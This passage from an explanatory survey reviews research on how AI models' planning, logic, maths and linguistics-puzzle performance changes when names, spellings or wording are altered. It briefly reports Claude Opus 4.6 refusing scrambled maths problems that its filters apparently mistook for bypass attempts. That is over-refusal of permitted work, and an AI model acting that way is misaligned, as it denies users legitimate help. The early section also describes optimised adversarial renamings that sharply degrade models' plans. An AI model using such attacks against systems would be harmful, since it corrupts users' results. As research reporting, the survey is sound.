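| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
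| Blocksworld, R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% | 92% | 80% | 76% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% | 96% | 52% | 44% |

Optimised names reduced both models to about 17% of their original score on Unlock, a task people can do without thinking. The names also lowered o4-mini's score, although it wasn't used in the training, so they exploit something the models have in common. But in Blocksworld, random words hurt o4-mini almost as much as optimised ones, which lowered its score by only another four points.

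Feedback helped R1 recover much of its lost performance in Go To Object and Blocksworld, but little in Unlock. R1 still did better than GPT-4, which rarely recovered in Mystery Blocksworld after 15 rounds. When models instead chose one action at a time and saw the result before choosing the next, R1 succeeded in 92% of Go To Object tasks and 53% of Unlock tasks with optimised names.

Training the small model mattered more than telling it to choose deceptive words. When the small model was told to invent deceptive names but not trained to, R1 still solved 63% of Unlock tasks. In Blocksworld, o4-mini scored 72% with those names and 44% with random words. Intuition about which names will mislead a model can therefore be wrong.

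It is less clear why the optimised names make plans fail. Obadinma and Zhu report that the names were not especially long or improbable as text. In Go To Object, R1's reasoning contained about 61 words of self-correction, such as "wait", with the original names, but only about four with the sets of optimised names that caused most plans to fail. R1 may have stopped checking its work. It could often explain what the names stood for when asked, so a failure to understand the task is not the whole reason.

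### Average names and worst-case names

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success is compatible with the failures in the stress test because the two studies measure different things. A test with random strings estimates the average share of tasks a model solves across randomly generated sets of names. The stress test searches for sets of names that make this share as low as possible. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks with each of 990 sets of names, but only 10% with each of ten others. Its average is about 94%, but someone who finds one of the ten bad sets can make it fail 90% of tasks.

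The stress test doesn't establish the true minimum either. Its percentages are averages over about 50 sets of names from the trained model, with five tasks for each set, so some sets may do more harm than the table suggests. Besides R1 and o4-mini, Obadinma and Zhu tested Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, and the attack transferred to both. They did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, the strongest planners in the other study, so we don't know how those models would perform.

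DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, possibly in different versions. It kept 63% of its Blocksworld score when random words replaced the names in the stress test, and 16% when random strings replaced them in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The tasks in the latter study were much larger and used PDDL, so the number of blocks and the prompt format may matter as much as the choice of names.

The relevant measure depends on who chooses the names. The average is relevant to someone whose files happen to contain arbitrary labels, and the worst case to a system that an attacker can tamper with. Someone who disguises a task but still wants a correct answer would look for names that reduce the model's accuracy as little as possible.

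### Placeholders, dictionary words and random strings

In the game study by Świechowski and colleagues, ordinary dictionary words did more harm than placeholders or random strings. The study covered 35 games, and models had to predict the state after five given moves. This tests only part of planning, because a model has to apply the rules correctly but doesn't have to choose the moves. The table shows how often each model got every fact in the final state right, with the retained share in brackets.

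| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 58% (79%) | 52% (71%) | 64% (88%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 43% (72%) | 31% (53%) | 41% (70%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% (21%) | 1% (4%) | 8% (20%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 1% (8%) | 0.1% (1%) | 6% (44%) |

The difference between placeholders and random strings was less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama did better with random strings, while the other two models did about equally well with both. All four models did better with random strings than with dictionary words, which is further reason to doubt that random strings caused the extra drop in o1-preview's score.

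Renaming hurt performance more as the sequence of moves grew longer. Placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.9 percentage points after one move and by 18.1 after ten. A small risk of confusing two labels at each step would produce this pattern, since one mistake carries over into every later state. The same risk may also help explain why R1 coped with small renamed Blocksworld problems but failed on large ones.

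Familiar content can also cause errors. The rules of a game called "farmers" omit two details that common sense suggests, including that a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind. The Gemini models applied the missing rules anyway and got the game state wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error even though it identified the omissions when asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes.

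### Two abilities behind a planning score

Applying rules correctly and finding a plan are different skills, and a single score may not show which one a model lacks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models with public weights 1,040 questions of eight types. Some are about a single step, such as whether an action is possible now or what it would change. Others are about everything that could happen later, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a fact true, or which facts must hold at some point in every valid plan.

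The researchers then fitted statistical models from educational testing, which estimate hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities and gave the chance of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much a question demands of each, and σ converts a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and 20% on the second succeeds 18% of the time, and even perfecting the first part would only raise that to 20%.

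Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers single steps, from structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable over many steps. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and with longer written reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly improved with either. The hardest type of question asks for an action that can never become possible. Models were right about 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer, and about 63% of the time on yes-or-no versions, where guessing would be right about half the time.

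In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of questions about reachable facts correctly with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its score rose to 70% when the researchers gave it a complete list of the reachable facts, and fell to 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list. Most of the program's errors occurred because the model described the problem wrongly in code. Whenever the program produced a correct list, the model answered correctly.

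The study did not rename anything, and its largest models had 27 billion parameters, so it can't show which ability suffers when names lose their meaning. The results from Corrêa and colleagues give some indication. With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro was furthest behind the best planner in Rovers (16 tasks solved to 31), Miconic (36 to 45) and Sokoban (15 to 22). With random strings as names, it solved only one fewer task in each domain. Unfamiliar names therefore add very little to the difficulty there, whether Gemini is limited by the search itself or by the length of the plans.

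## Can models judge an argument by its form when the content is false or meaningless?

Whether the content is believable now has almost no effect on how strong language models judge short arguments, and they show far less bias than people did in classic experiments. They are less consistent on longer problems when meaningless symbols replace the words. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so validity depends on form alone. The simplest examples are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion.

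| Content | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | All mammals are animals. All dogs are mammals. So all dogs are animals. | All mammals are animals. All dogs are animals. So all dogs are mammals. |
| Unbelievable conclusion | All mammals are plants. All dogs are mammals. So all dogs are plants. | All mammals are animals. All lizards are animals. So all lizards are mammals. |
| Nonsense | All vorps are nims. All teks are vorps. So all teks are nims. | All vorps are nims. All teks are nims. So all teks are vorps. |

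The three valid arguments have the same form, and the conclusion "all dogs are plants" is false only because one of the premises is false. The invalid arguments also share a form, and the lizard example shows that this form is invalid because both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Logicians use this kind of renaming to prove that an argument is invalid, keeping the form and finding words that make the premises true and the conclusion false.

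### Belief and logic in people

People find it hard to ignore their beliefs when judging whether an argument is valid. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The figures for invalid arguments were 71% and 10%. On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. Psychologists call this influence of believability a content effect.

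Content can also help. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people pick A and 4 or A alone. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, used the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three-quarters of their 40 students solved this version by checking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the version with letters and numbers. Psychologists disagree about whether the two versions are the same task, because catching people who break a rule may differ from testing whether a rule is true. Still, a model that does worse with arbitrary symbols is like people in that respect.

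In *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave language models syllogisms and Wason tasks. Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content supported the logic, and they handled realistic Wason rules better than arbitrary ones. Later work by Kim, Valentino and Freitas suggests that models' internal mechanisms for judging validity are entangled with their knowledge of the world.

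### SemEval's measure of the content effect

SemEval, a yearly workshop where research teams compete on shared language tasks, devoted Task 11 to the content effect in 2026. Teams received 960 English syllogisms, split almost evenly between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The correct answer is "invalid", although the conclusion is true. One of the four subtasks tested English syllogisms, and another covered 12 languages. The other two added irrelevant premises, which systems had to separate from the relevant ones.

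The organisers measure accuracy separately for valid believable (VB), valid unbelievable (VU), invalid believable (IB) and invalid unbelievable (IU) arguments. The content effect is the average of four gaps between these accuracies:

CE = (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|) / 4

The combined score then reduces a system's accuracy according to its content effect:

Score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

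Two invented systems show how heavy the penalty is.

| System | VB | VU | IB | IU | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 10 | 28.0 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90.0 |

System A makes half as many errors as B, but its score is less than a third of B's because all of its errors occur where belief and logic conflict. The formula works only with the content effect (CE) in percentage points. Entering A's CE as 0.10 rather than 10 would give a score of 86.7. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) confirms this scale, reporting 95.29% accuracy and a CE of 3.21, which give the system's official score of about 39.1.

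People in the 1983 experiments were 89% and 56% accurate on valid arguments, and 29% and 90% accurate on invalid ones. The same formula gives them a content effect of 47 and a score of about 13.5. These results are only roughly comparable with those of the SemEval systems because the arguments were different.

The score is unreliable near the top. The English validity test had only 191 arguments, or about 48 in each group. A system with a single error has an accuracy of 99.5% and a content effect of about 1, which cuts its score from 100 to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues also worked out what an unbiased system would score if it had the same true accuracy a in every group of N arguments. Chance differences between the groups would still produce an average content effect of about

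200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

For a system with 98% accuracy, this comes to about 2.3, enough to cut its score to less than half that of a perfect system. Only four of the English validity entries had a significantly larger content effect than simulated unbiased systems.

The content effect measure also doesn't isolate the influence of believability. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested a pipeline that was right on about 52% of valid arguments and 98% of invalid ones. Believability changed its accuracy by less than four points, but its content effect was 26 because two of the four accuracy gaps in the measure compare valid arguments with invalid ones. A system that labels too many arguments invalid gets a high content effect even if the content doesn't influence its answers.

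### Who decides whether the argument is valid

Several teams got a perfect score on the English validity test, but a perfect score does not always mean that a language model did the reasoning. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model. In one, Gemini judged each argument itself. In the other, it only rewrote the argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A", and a short program looked up whether that form was valid. A syllogism can take only 256 forms, of which 24 are valid, so the program needs only a small table. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also used a table of the 24 valid forms and scored 100.

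| System on the English validity test | What judged validity | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | Language model | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a table of forms | Program | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B with a theorem prover | Program | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |

Gemini alone scores less than half as high as Gemini with the table, but the gap amounts to only a handful of arguments. Without the table, Gemini's content effect of 2.1 is also about what chance would produce in an unbiased system with the same accuracy. Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of its errors to believable conclusions and others to phrases such as "a number of", but the errors could differ if the test were repeated. This test therefore gives little sign that belief still affects Gemini's judgement.

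Smaller models still show a clear content effect. Kartáč and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, on 500 of the practice arguments. On its own, it was right 84% of the time, with a content effect of 14.7. When it translated each sentence into a logical formula and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) judged validity, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3. When the model judged the formulas itself, it did worse than with ordinary sentences, as accuracy fell to 79% and the content effect rose to 20.2. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as names, so formal notation alone did not remove the content.

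A solver cannot correct a bad translation. Akinfaderin and Diallo combined five classifiers built from open models and used a solver only when the classifiers split three to two. The solver overturned 30 of the majority's verdicts, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. In all 11 mistakes, the solver rejected a valid argument after a model had mistranslated its structure, for example by mishandling the double negative in "There are no humans that are not made of glass". Eight of the 11 arguments had unbelievable content, so believability may still affect translation, although 11 cases are too few to tell.

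Training can also produce a perfect score without a solver. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small network to label arguments as valid or invalid. They generated over 20,000 examples from the 256 forms, using believable combinations of nouns, unbelievable ones, and nonsense terms. The network made no errors in the English or multilingual validity tests. Every version they tried reached 100% in English, even one with no penalty for bias, so the training examples were probably enough. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a general model with seven billion parameters on arguments with placeholders and reached 96.3%. These results show that a network can learn to ignore content in a small, fixed family of arguments. They provide little evidence about arguments outside that family, and Shaikh and colleagues'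 accuracy fell to 89% when the test combined 12 languages with irrelevant premises.

The answers marked as correct are sometimes open to dispute. Kartáč and colleagues found that 10 of their system's 21 errors on the practice arguments came from wrong labels in the data. Other disagreements came from wording such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant", which the organisers read as "no flower is a plant" and the team read as "not every flower is a plant".

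### Names in logic programs

In longer problems, names also serve to keep many facts and rules apart. In answer set programming, a program consists of facts and rules such as "if x is a bird and there is no evidence that x is a penguin, then x flies". An answer set is a complete set of conclusions that fits the rules, and a program can have several. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, generated 3,000 of these programs. They named each program's properties and relations with either labels such as P1 and P2, random words, or related words such as "bird" and "flying". The rules with related words weren't necessarily true.

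The table below shows averages for 14 models. The first two rows use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a model is right when it gives a label) and recall (the share of that label's cases it finds).

| Task | P1, P2, ... | Random words | Related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a fact is true, false or unknown | 66.5% | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| Check a proposed answer set | 64.4% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
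| Produce a complete answer set | 22.3% | 24.7% | 22.6% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models can anchor their reasoning to words with some meaning. But random words helped at least as much as related ones in two of the three tasks, so a likelier explanation is that P1 and P2 are easier to confuse than two different words. The differences are also small, and each program appeared with only one kind of name, so some of the programs with numbered labels may have been harder.

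For the best models, the effect of names depended on the task. OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 98% and 99% with all three kinds of names when it only had to classify a fact. When it had to produce a complete answer set, it scored 53% with numbered labels and 59% with random words. On the same task, o4-mini scored 59% and 66%. Names seem to matter more when a model has to keep track of a whole set of conclusions.

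These results differ from those of Świechowski and colleagues, who found that dictionary words harmed performance more than placeholders did when models followed the rules of a game. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither supports a general rule that words are better or worse than numbered labels.

### Changed verdicts after renaming

The tests by Zhou and colleagues are more direct because each problem appears with its original names and with new ones. Renaming changed a model's verdict a third of the time on average. In a fully renamed problem, "TikTok is a social media application" might become "object a has property P". The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given the premises. The rates below come from 400 pairs in which the experimenters renamed an object or a property. For comparison, the last column gives the rates after changes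 to the set of premises.

| Model | Changed verdicts, renaming | Changed verdicts, premise edits |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28% | 14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 19% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 35% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 16% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 37% | 22% |

A model that changed its verdict may have been wrong to begin with, and not all the changes were due to names. A language model translated each altered formula back into English, which could also change the wording, and models sometimes change their verdict after almost any edit. The premise edits went through the same translation, so they are a useful baseline. Compared with those edits, renaming roughly doubled the rate of changed verdicts for most of the models and tripled it for Claude.

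In one case, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text summarisation system to be true, then answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful names. A model might do this because it had been using knowledge of the subject to fill gaps in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that models also answered "unknown" too often on logic programs, giving that answer 47% of the time although it was correct in only 27% of cases.

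These failures are compatible with Gemini's near-perfect syllogisms because Zhou and colleagues used harder problems, on which the models scored only 65% to 74% with the original names. The tests are also difficult in different ways. SemEval's arguments use familiar words throughout, and a system has to resist what those words suggest. Replacing names with abstract symbols leaves no belief to resist, but it also removes any help the model was getting from the words.

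### Equivalent rewrites and disguised puzzles

Other tests keep the names but make the description harder to follow. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems in ways meant to preserve the answer. Their test set, *LogiQAte*, has 1,108 questions. The table shows GPT-5's scores when the prompt had no worked examples.

| Type of problem | Typical rewrite | Original | Rewritten |
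|---|---|---|---|
| Logical arguments | Add double negatives | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | Replace "brother" with a chain of relatives | 52% | 45–46% |
| Number series | Replace numbers with planet names or codes | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | Add detours that cancel out | 64% | 44% |

Borah and colleagues report an average relative drop of 28.8%. In their table, GPT-5's relative drop averages 27%, which is about 21 points in absolute terms. The 28.8% average appears to cover only four of the six main models. Including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged a drop of about 46%, would raise the average to about 34%.

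The average is good evidence that roundabout descriptions make models less accurate, but poor evidence about the effect of changing names, because these descriptions also add steps. A chain of relatives adds people to keep track of, too. Replacing 4 with "Mars" comes closest to renaming, but the pattern in a series depends on the numbers' values, so the solver has to recover the value before it can continue the series.

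Some of the rewrites are not strictly equivalent either. One replaces "humans are mammals" with a denial of the claim that if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. This implies that all humans are mammals, but also that something exists that is not an animal. Another treats a sister-in-law's husband as a brother, which he need not be. Two people who tried the questions averaged up to 99% on both versions, so such flaws probably don't explain most of the drop.

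Disguising a problem can even help. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles to make them trivial. For example, the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river might get a boat big enough for all of them. Models that could solve the original puzzles often failed the trivial versions, and their errors suggested they were recalling the original solutions. They did better on problems with the same logic as the trivial versions but a different story.

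## Do mathematics and language puzzles survive changed names, numbers and spellings?

Changing the names in a school maths problem barely lowers AI models' accuracy, because the calculation stays the same. In 2024, larger numbers and irrelevant details seemed to lower it much more, but re-examinations in 2026 traced a good part of that drop to the design of the test. Models lose more accuracy on puzzles about unfamiliar languages when the spelling changes, and the best models' scores fell from about 59% to 48%.

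### Templates for school problems

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024, the strongest models solved about 95% of its test questions, but some of those questions may have been in their training text. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates that could produce new versions.

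A template replaces names and numbers with variables and states which values they can take. An invented example is "[name] picks [x] [fruit] on Friday and [y] on Saturday, then shares them equally among [z] friends. How many does each friend get?" The answer is (x + y)/z, and the template must require that z divides x + y so that each friend gets a whole number of fruit. With Oliver, kiwis, 20, 28 and 6, the answer is 8. With Maria, plums, 35, 49 and 7, it is 12.

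Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt. They also made harder versions by adding conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and other versions by adding a clause that should not affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
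| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |

The second column of scores combines two changes, which the researchers also tested separately. When they changed only the names of people, places, foods and currencies, a model's original score was close to the middle of its scores on the new versions. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores and spread them out more, and changing both lowered them further.

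This is a much weaker form of renaming than Mystery Blocksworld, where every action and relation gets a new name, or a formal proof in which every identifier changes. Words such as "shares equally" stay in the problem, so the solver can still recognize that it should divide. Models may well have relied on these verbs, even though the result shows that they weren't relying on details such as Oliver and his kiwis.

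Even so, changing names altered some individual answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a solver that understands a question should get the renamed version right whenever it gets the original right, but Gemma 2 9B did not always do so. However, almost any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer, and this experiment has no baseline for that effect. The logic study by Zhou and colleagues had one, because it compared renaming with changes to the premises.

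Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance produces a similar spread. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21/100), or 4.1 points. Gemma's reported standard deviation was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong comparison, because an ideal reasoner would always solve the questions it understands, so its score would hardly vary. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

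### Larger numbers in the new questions

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the original models, all with public weights. Fifty versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds the first version hard will probably struggle with the rest. The researchers dealt with this by using a mixed-effects model, which gives each template its own level of difficulty:

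log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βV + uᵢ

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and uᵢ is how easy template i is for the language model being tested. A negative β means the new versions are harder. To see how much β depended on the choice of questions, they refitted the equation up to 2,000 times on random resamples of the 100 templates.

Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop when tested individually. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm, and after a correction for this, only the drop in Microsoft's phi-2, from 60% to 40%, was still significant.

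Some of the other drops may still be real. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was −5.3 points. A single set of 100 original questions is too small to establish a drop of that size for one model. The 19 drops also aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions. If the new versions were harder for some ordinary reason, all the models' scores would tend to fall.

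Długosz and colleagues found such a reason in the new versions' numbers, which are larger than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding the base-10 logarithms of every whole number in a question, so multiplying a number by ten adds one to the total. The numbers 20, 28 and 6 give about 3.5, while 200, 280 and 60 give about 6.5. Once the equation included this measure, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. It remained significant in the other four, which were phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

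Even phi-2 may have had more trouble with arithmetic than with the problems themselves. When it wrote a short Python program to do the calculation, it solved 63% of the original questions and 67% of the new ones. The format of the solved examples also mattered. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four other formats that Długosz and colleagues tried.

The original results also seem to contain errors. For five models, the base model and the one trained to follow instructions have identical published scores on the new versions, even though two of these pairs differ by 13 and 17 points on the original questions. Some entries look copied, including Gemma 7B's reported fall from 50% to 26%. In the rerun, its score stayed at 48%.

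All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the rerun corrects the historical record but doesn't show how current models perform. The rerun also changed names and numbers together, and scores fell by only about five points on average, so it gives no reason to think that changing names alone would lower them much.

### Clauses that should not matter

Adding irrelevant clauses to problems caused the largest drops in accuracy in 2024. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185. Llama's score did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and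 colleagues concluded that models copy familiar solution steps instead of reasoning formally.

A more charitable explanation is that school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a solver may assume the writer mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. A rerun in March 2026 tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of which were usable. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in 2024.

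However, many of the new clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as one that gave a second price for the same item. GPT-5.5 checked all 945 questions and kept only the 117 (12%) where it judged the new clause truly irrelevant, for example a bulk discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On those 117, the models lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the questions and kept 36%. The two checkers agreed only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the drop disappeared whichever one did the filtering.

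With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points in either direction, so a small effect could remain, but not a loss as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points. The bigger weakness is that language models did the filtering, and they may have removed clauses that confuse language models as well as clauses that are truly ambiguous. Human review would help separate the two.

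Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every error from 2024, either. One question includes current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and the task is to work out what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, even though the word "now" makes it fairly clear that last year's prices don't apply.

### Altered competition problems

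Grade-school problems are too easy to show differences between strong models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. They altered the text in 13 ways without changing the numbers or answers.

| Kind of alteration | What happens to the text | Changes names? |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes (3) | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words replaced by opposites; words put inside wrappers | The last two |
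| Mixing (3) | Lines, words or characters alternate with those of another problem | No |
| Reversal (3) | Sentences, words or the letters of each word appear in reverse order | No |
| Layout (4) | Text runs in a zigzag, round a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns | No |

Only replacing words with their opposites gives them misleading names. For example, "Let p be the least prime number" becomes "Forbid p be the most antiprime number", and the prompt defines "Forbid" as "Let", "most" as "least" and so on. The wrappers turn "number" into "2(number)", so the original word is still visible. In both cases, a model can use the definitions to restore the familiar problem before solving it, so the test doesn't show whether it could solve the problem in the new words.

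All eight models, including the small ones, did relatively well on the word changes. The gap between models came from the other alterations. Golikov and colleagues report an average drop across all 13 alterations of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B, which both have public weights.

Claude Opus 4.6's performance dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer when the prompt involved rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass them. Gemini 1.5 Pro had similarly refused the Mystery Blocksworld prompts. These refusals don't show whether either model could have solved the problems.

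Alterations that break words into separate characters caused most of the damage. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on some of these. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows to 65% when it ran up and down columns. The mathematics was identical, so the drop must come from difficulty recovering the text.

Recovering the text also uses up tokens. The models had a limit of about 32,000, and any answer that went over it counted as wrong. When the problem was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing. When Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt, the models with public weights did worse on the last problem than when it appeared alone. A long decoding may therefore also make a model worse at the mathematics, even if it decodes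 the text correctly.

### Languages with a new spelling

In a linguistics olympiad, students receive a few phrases in a language they don't know, with translations, and work out its rules from them. A model that already knows the language can answer without working out the rules. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by respelling the languages in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They also removed the languages' names and clues about where people speak them.

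Respelling is renaming applied to letters. In the small invented language in the table, every t becomes k, every k becomes m, and so on, with vowels replacing vowels and consonants replacing consonants.

| Meaning | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| house | tamu | kose |
| houses | tamuli | koseta |
| river | seko | limu |
| rivers (to find) | sekoli | limuta |

Comparing "house" with "houses" reveals the plural ending, which is "-li" in the first version and "-ta" in the second. Adding it to the word for "river" gives the answer. Both versions require the same steps, but someone who already spoke the language could answer only the first from memory.

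Real languages need more care because their rules often depend on sounds. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping vowels at random would break the link between the ending and the vowel before it. A valid respelling can swap the pair e, i with the pair o, u, but it must keep each pair together. Khouja and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules for every puzzle and kept borrowed words that could help a solver. In a puzzle about Taa, for instance, many students had started by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box". Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved every puzzle.

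The benchmark has 6,995 short questions, with up to six respellings of each puzzle, and only exact answers count as correct. The best models scored about 59% with the original spelling. The highest score after respelling was GPT-5's 48%, roughly 81% of that. Written reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the respelled puzzles from 30% to 44%. Difficulty affected scores even more than spelling did. GPT-5 solved 81% of the respelled questions at the easiest level and about 31% at the hardest.

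Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by the model's worst result across all its versions, which lowered GPT-5's score to 29%. Some of that further drop would occur even if spelling had no effect, because the worst of several attempts is nearly always below the average.

### Lost knowledge or unfamiliar text

Respelling keeps a model from using what it knows about a language, but it also produces odd strings of letters that may be harder to read. To test how often a model could answer from knowledge alone, Khouja and colleagues deleted the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions correctly in the original spelling, compared with 2% after respelling. In one case it simply translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

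Little of this knowledge comes from memorizing the published answers. Khouja and colleagues obtained five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Respelling lowered scores on these puzzles too, from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 25% to 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o. Five puzzles are too few for a precise estimate.

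People also scored lower on respelled puzzles. In a randomised trial, 172 English speakers who knew no other language each tried one of six easier puzzles. Those given the original spelling averaged 21.7%, and those given the new spelling averaged 16.0%. Most had no prior knowledge of the languages that respelling could hide, although English may have helped a little with the Umbrian puzzle, which also included Latin. People with respelled puzzles tended to give up sooner, perhaps because the words looked more forbidding. The evidence is weak because blind guessing would have earned about 9% and only half of the participants did better than guessing.

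The paper gives two different figures for the drop in models' average score on the same six puzzles, from 45% to 37% in one place and from 28% to 15% in another. It gives no separate figure for reasoning models, but reports that their scores dropped less than other models' and about as much as people's. If that is right, the drop on these easy puzzles is no evidence that reasoning models depend on knowledge more than people do.

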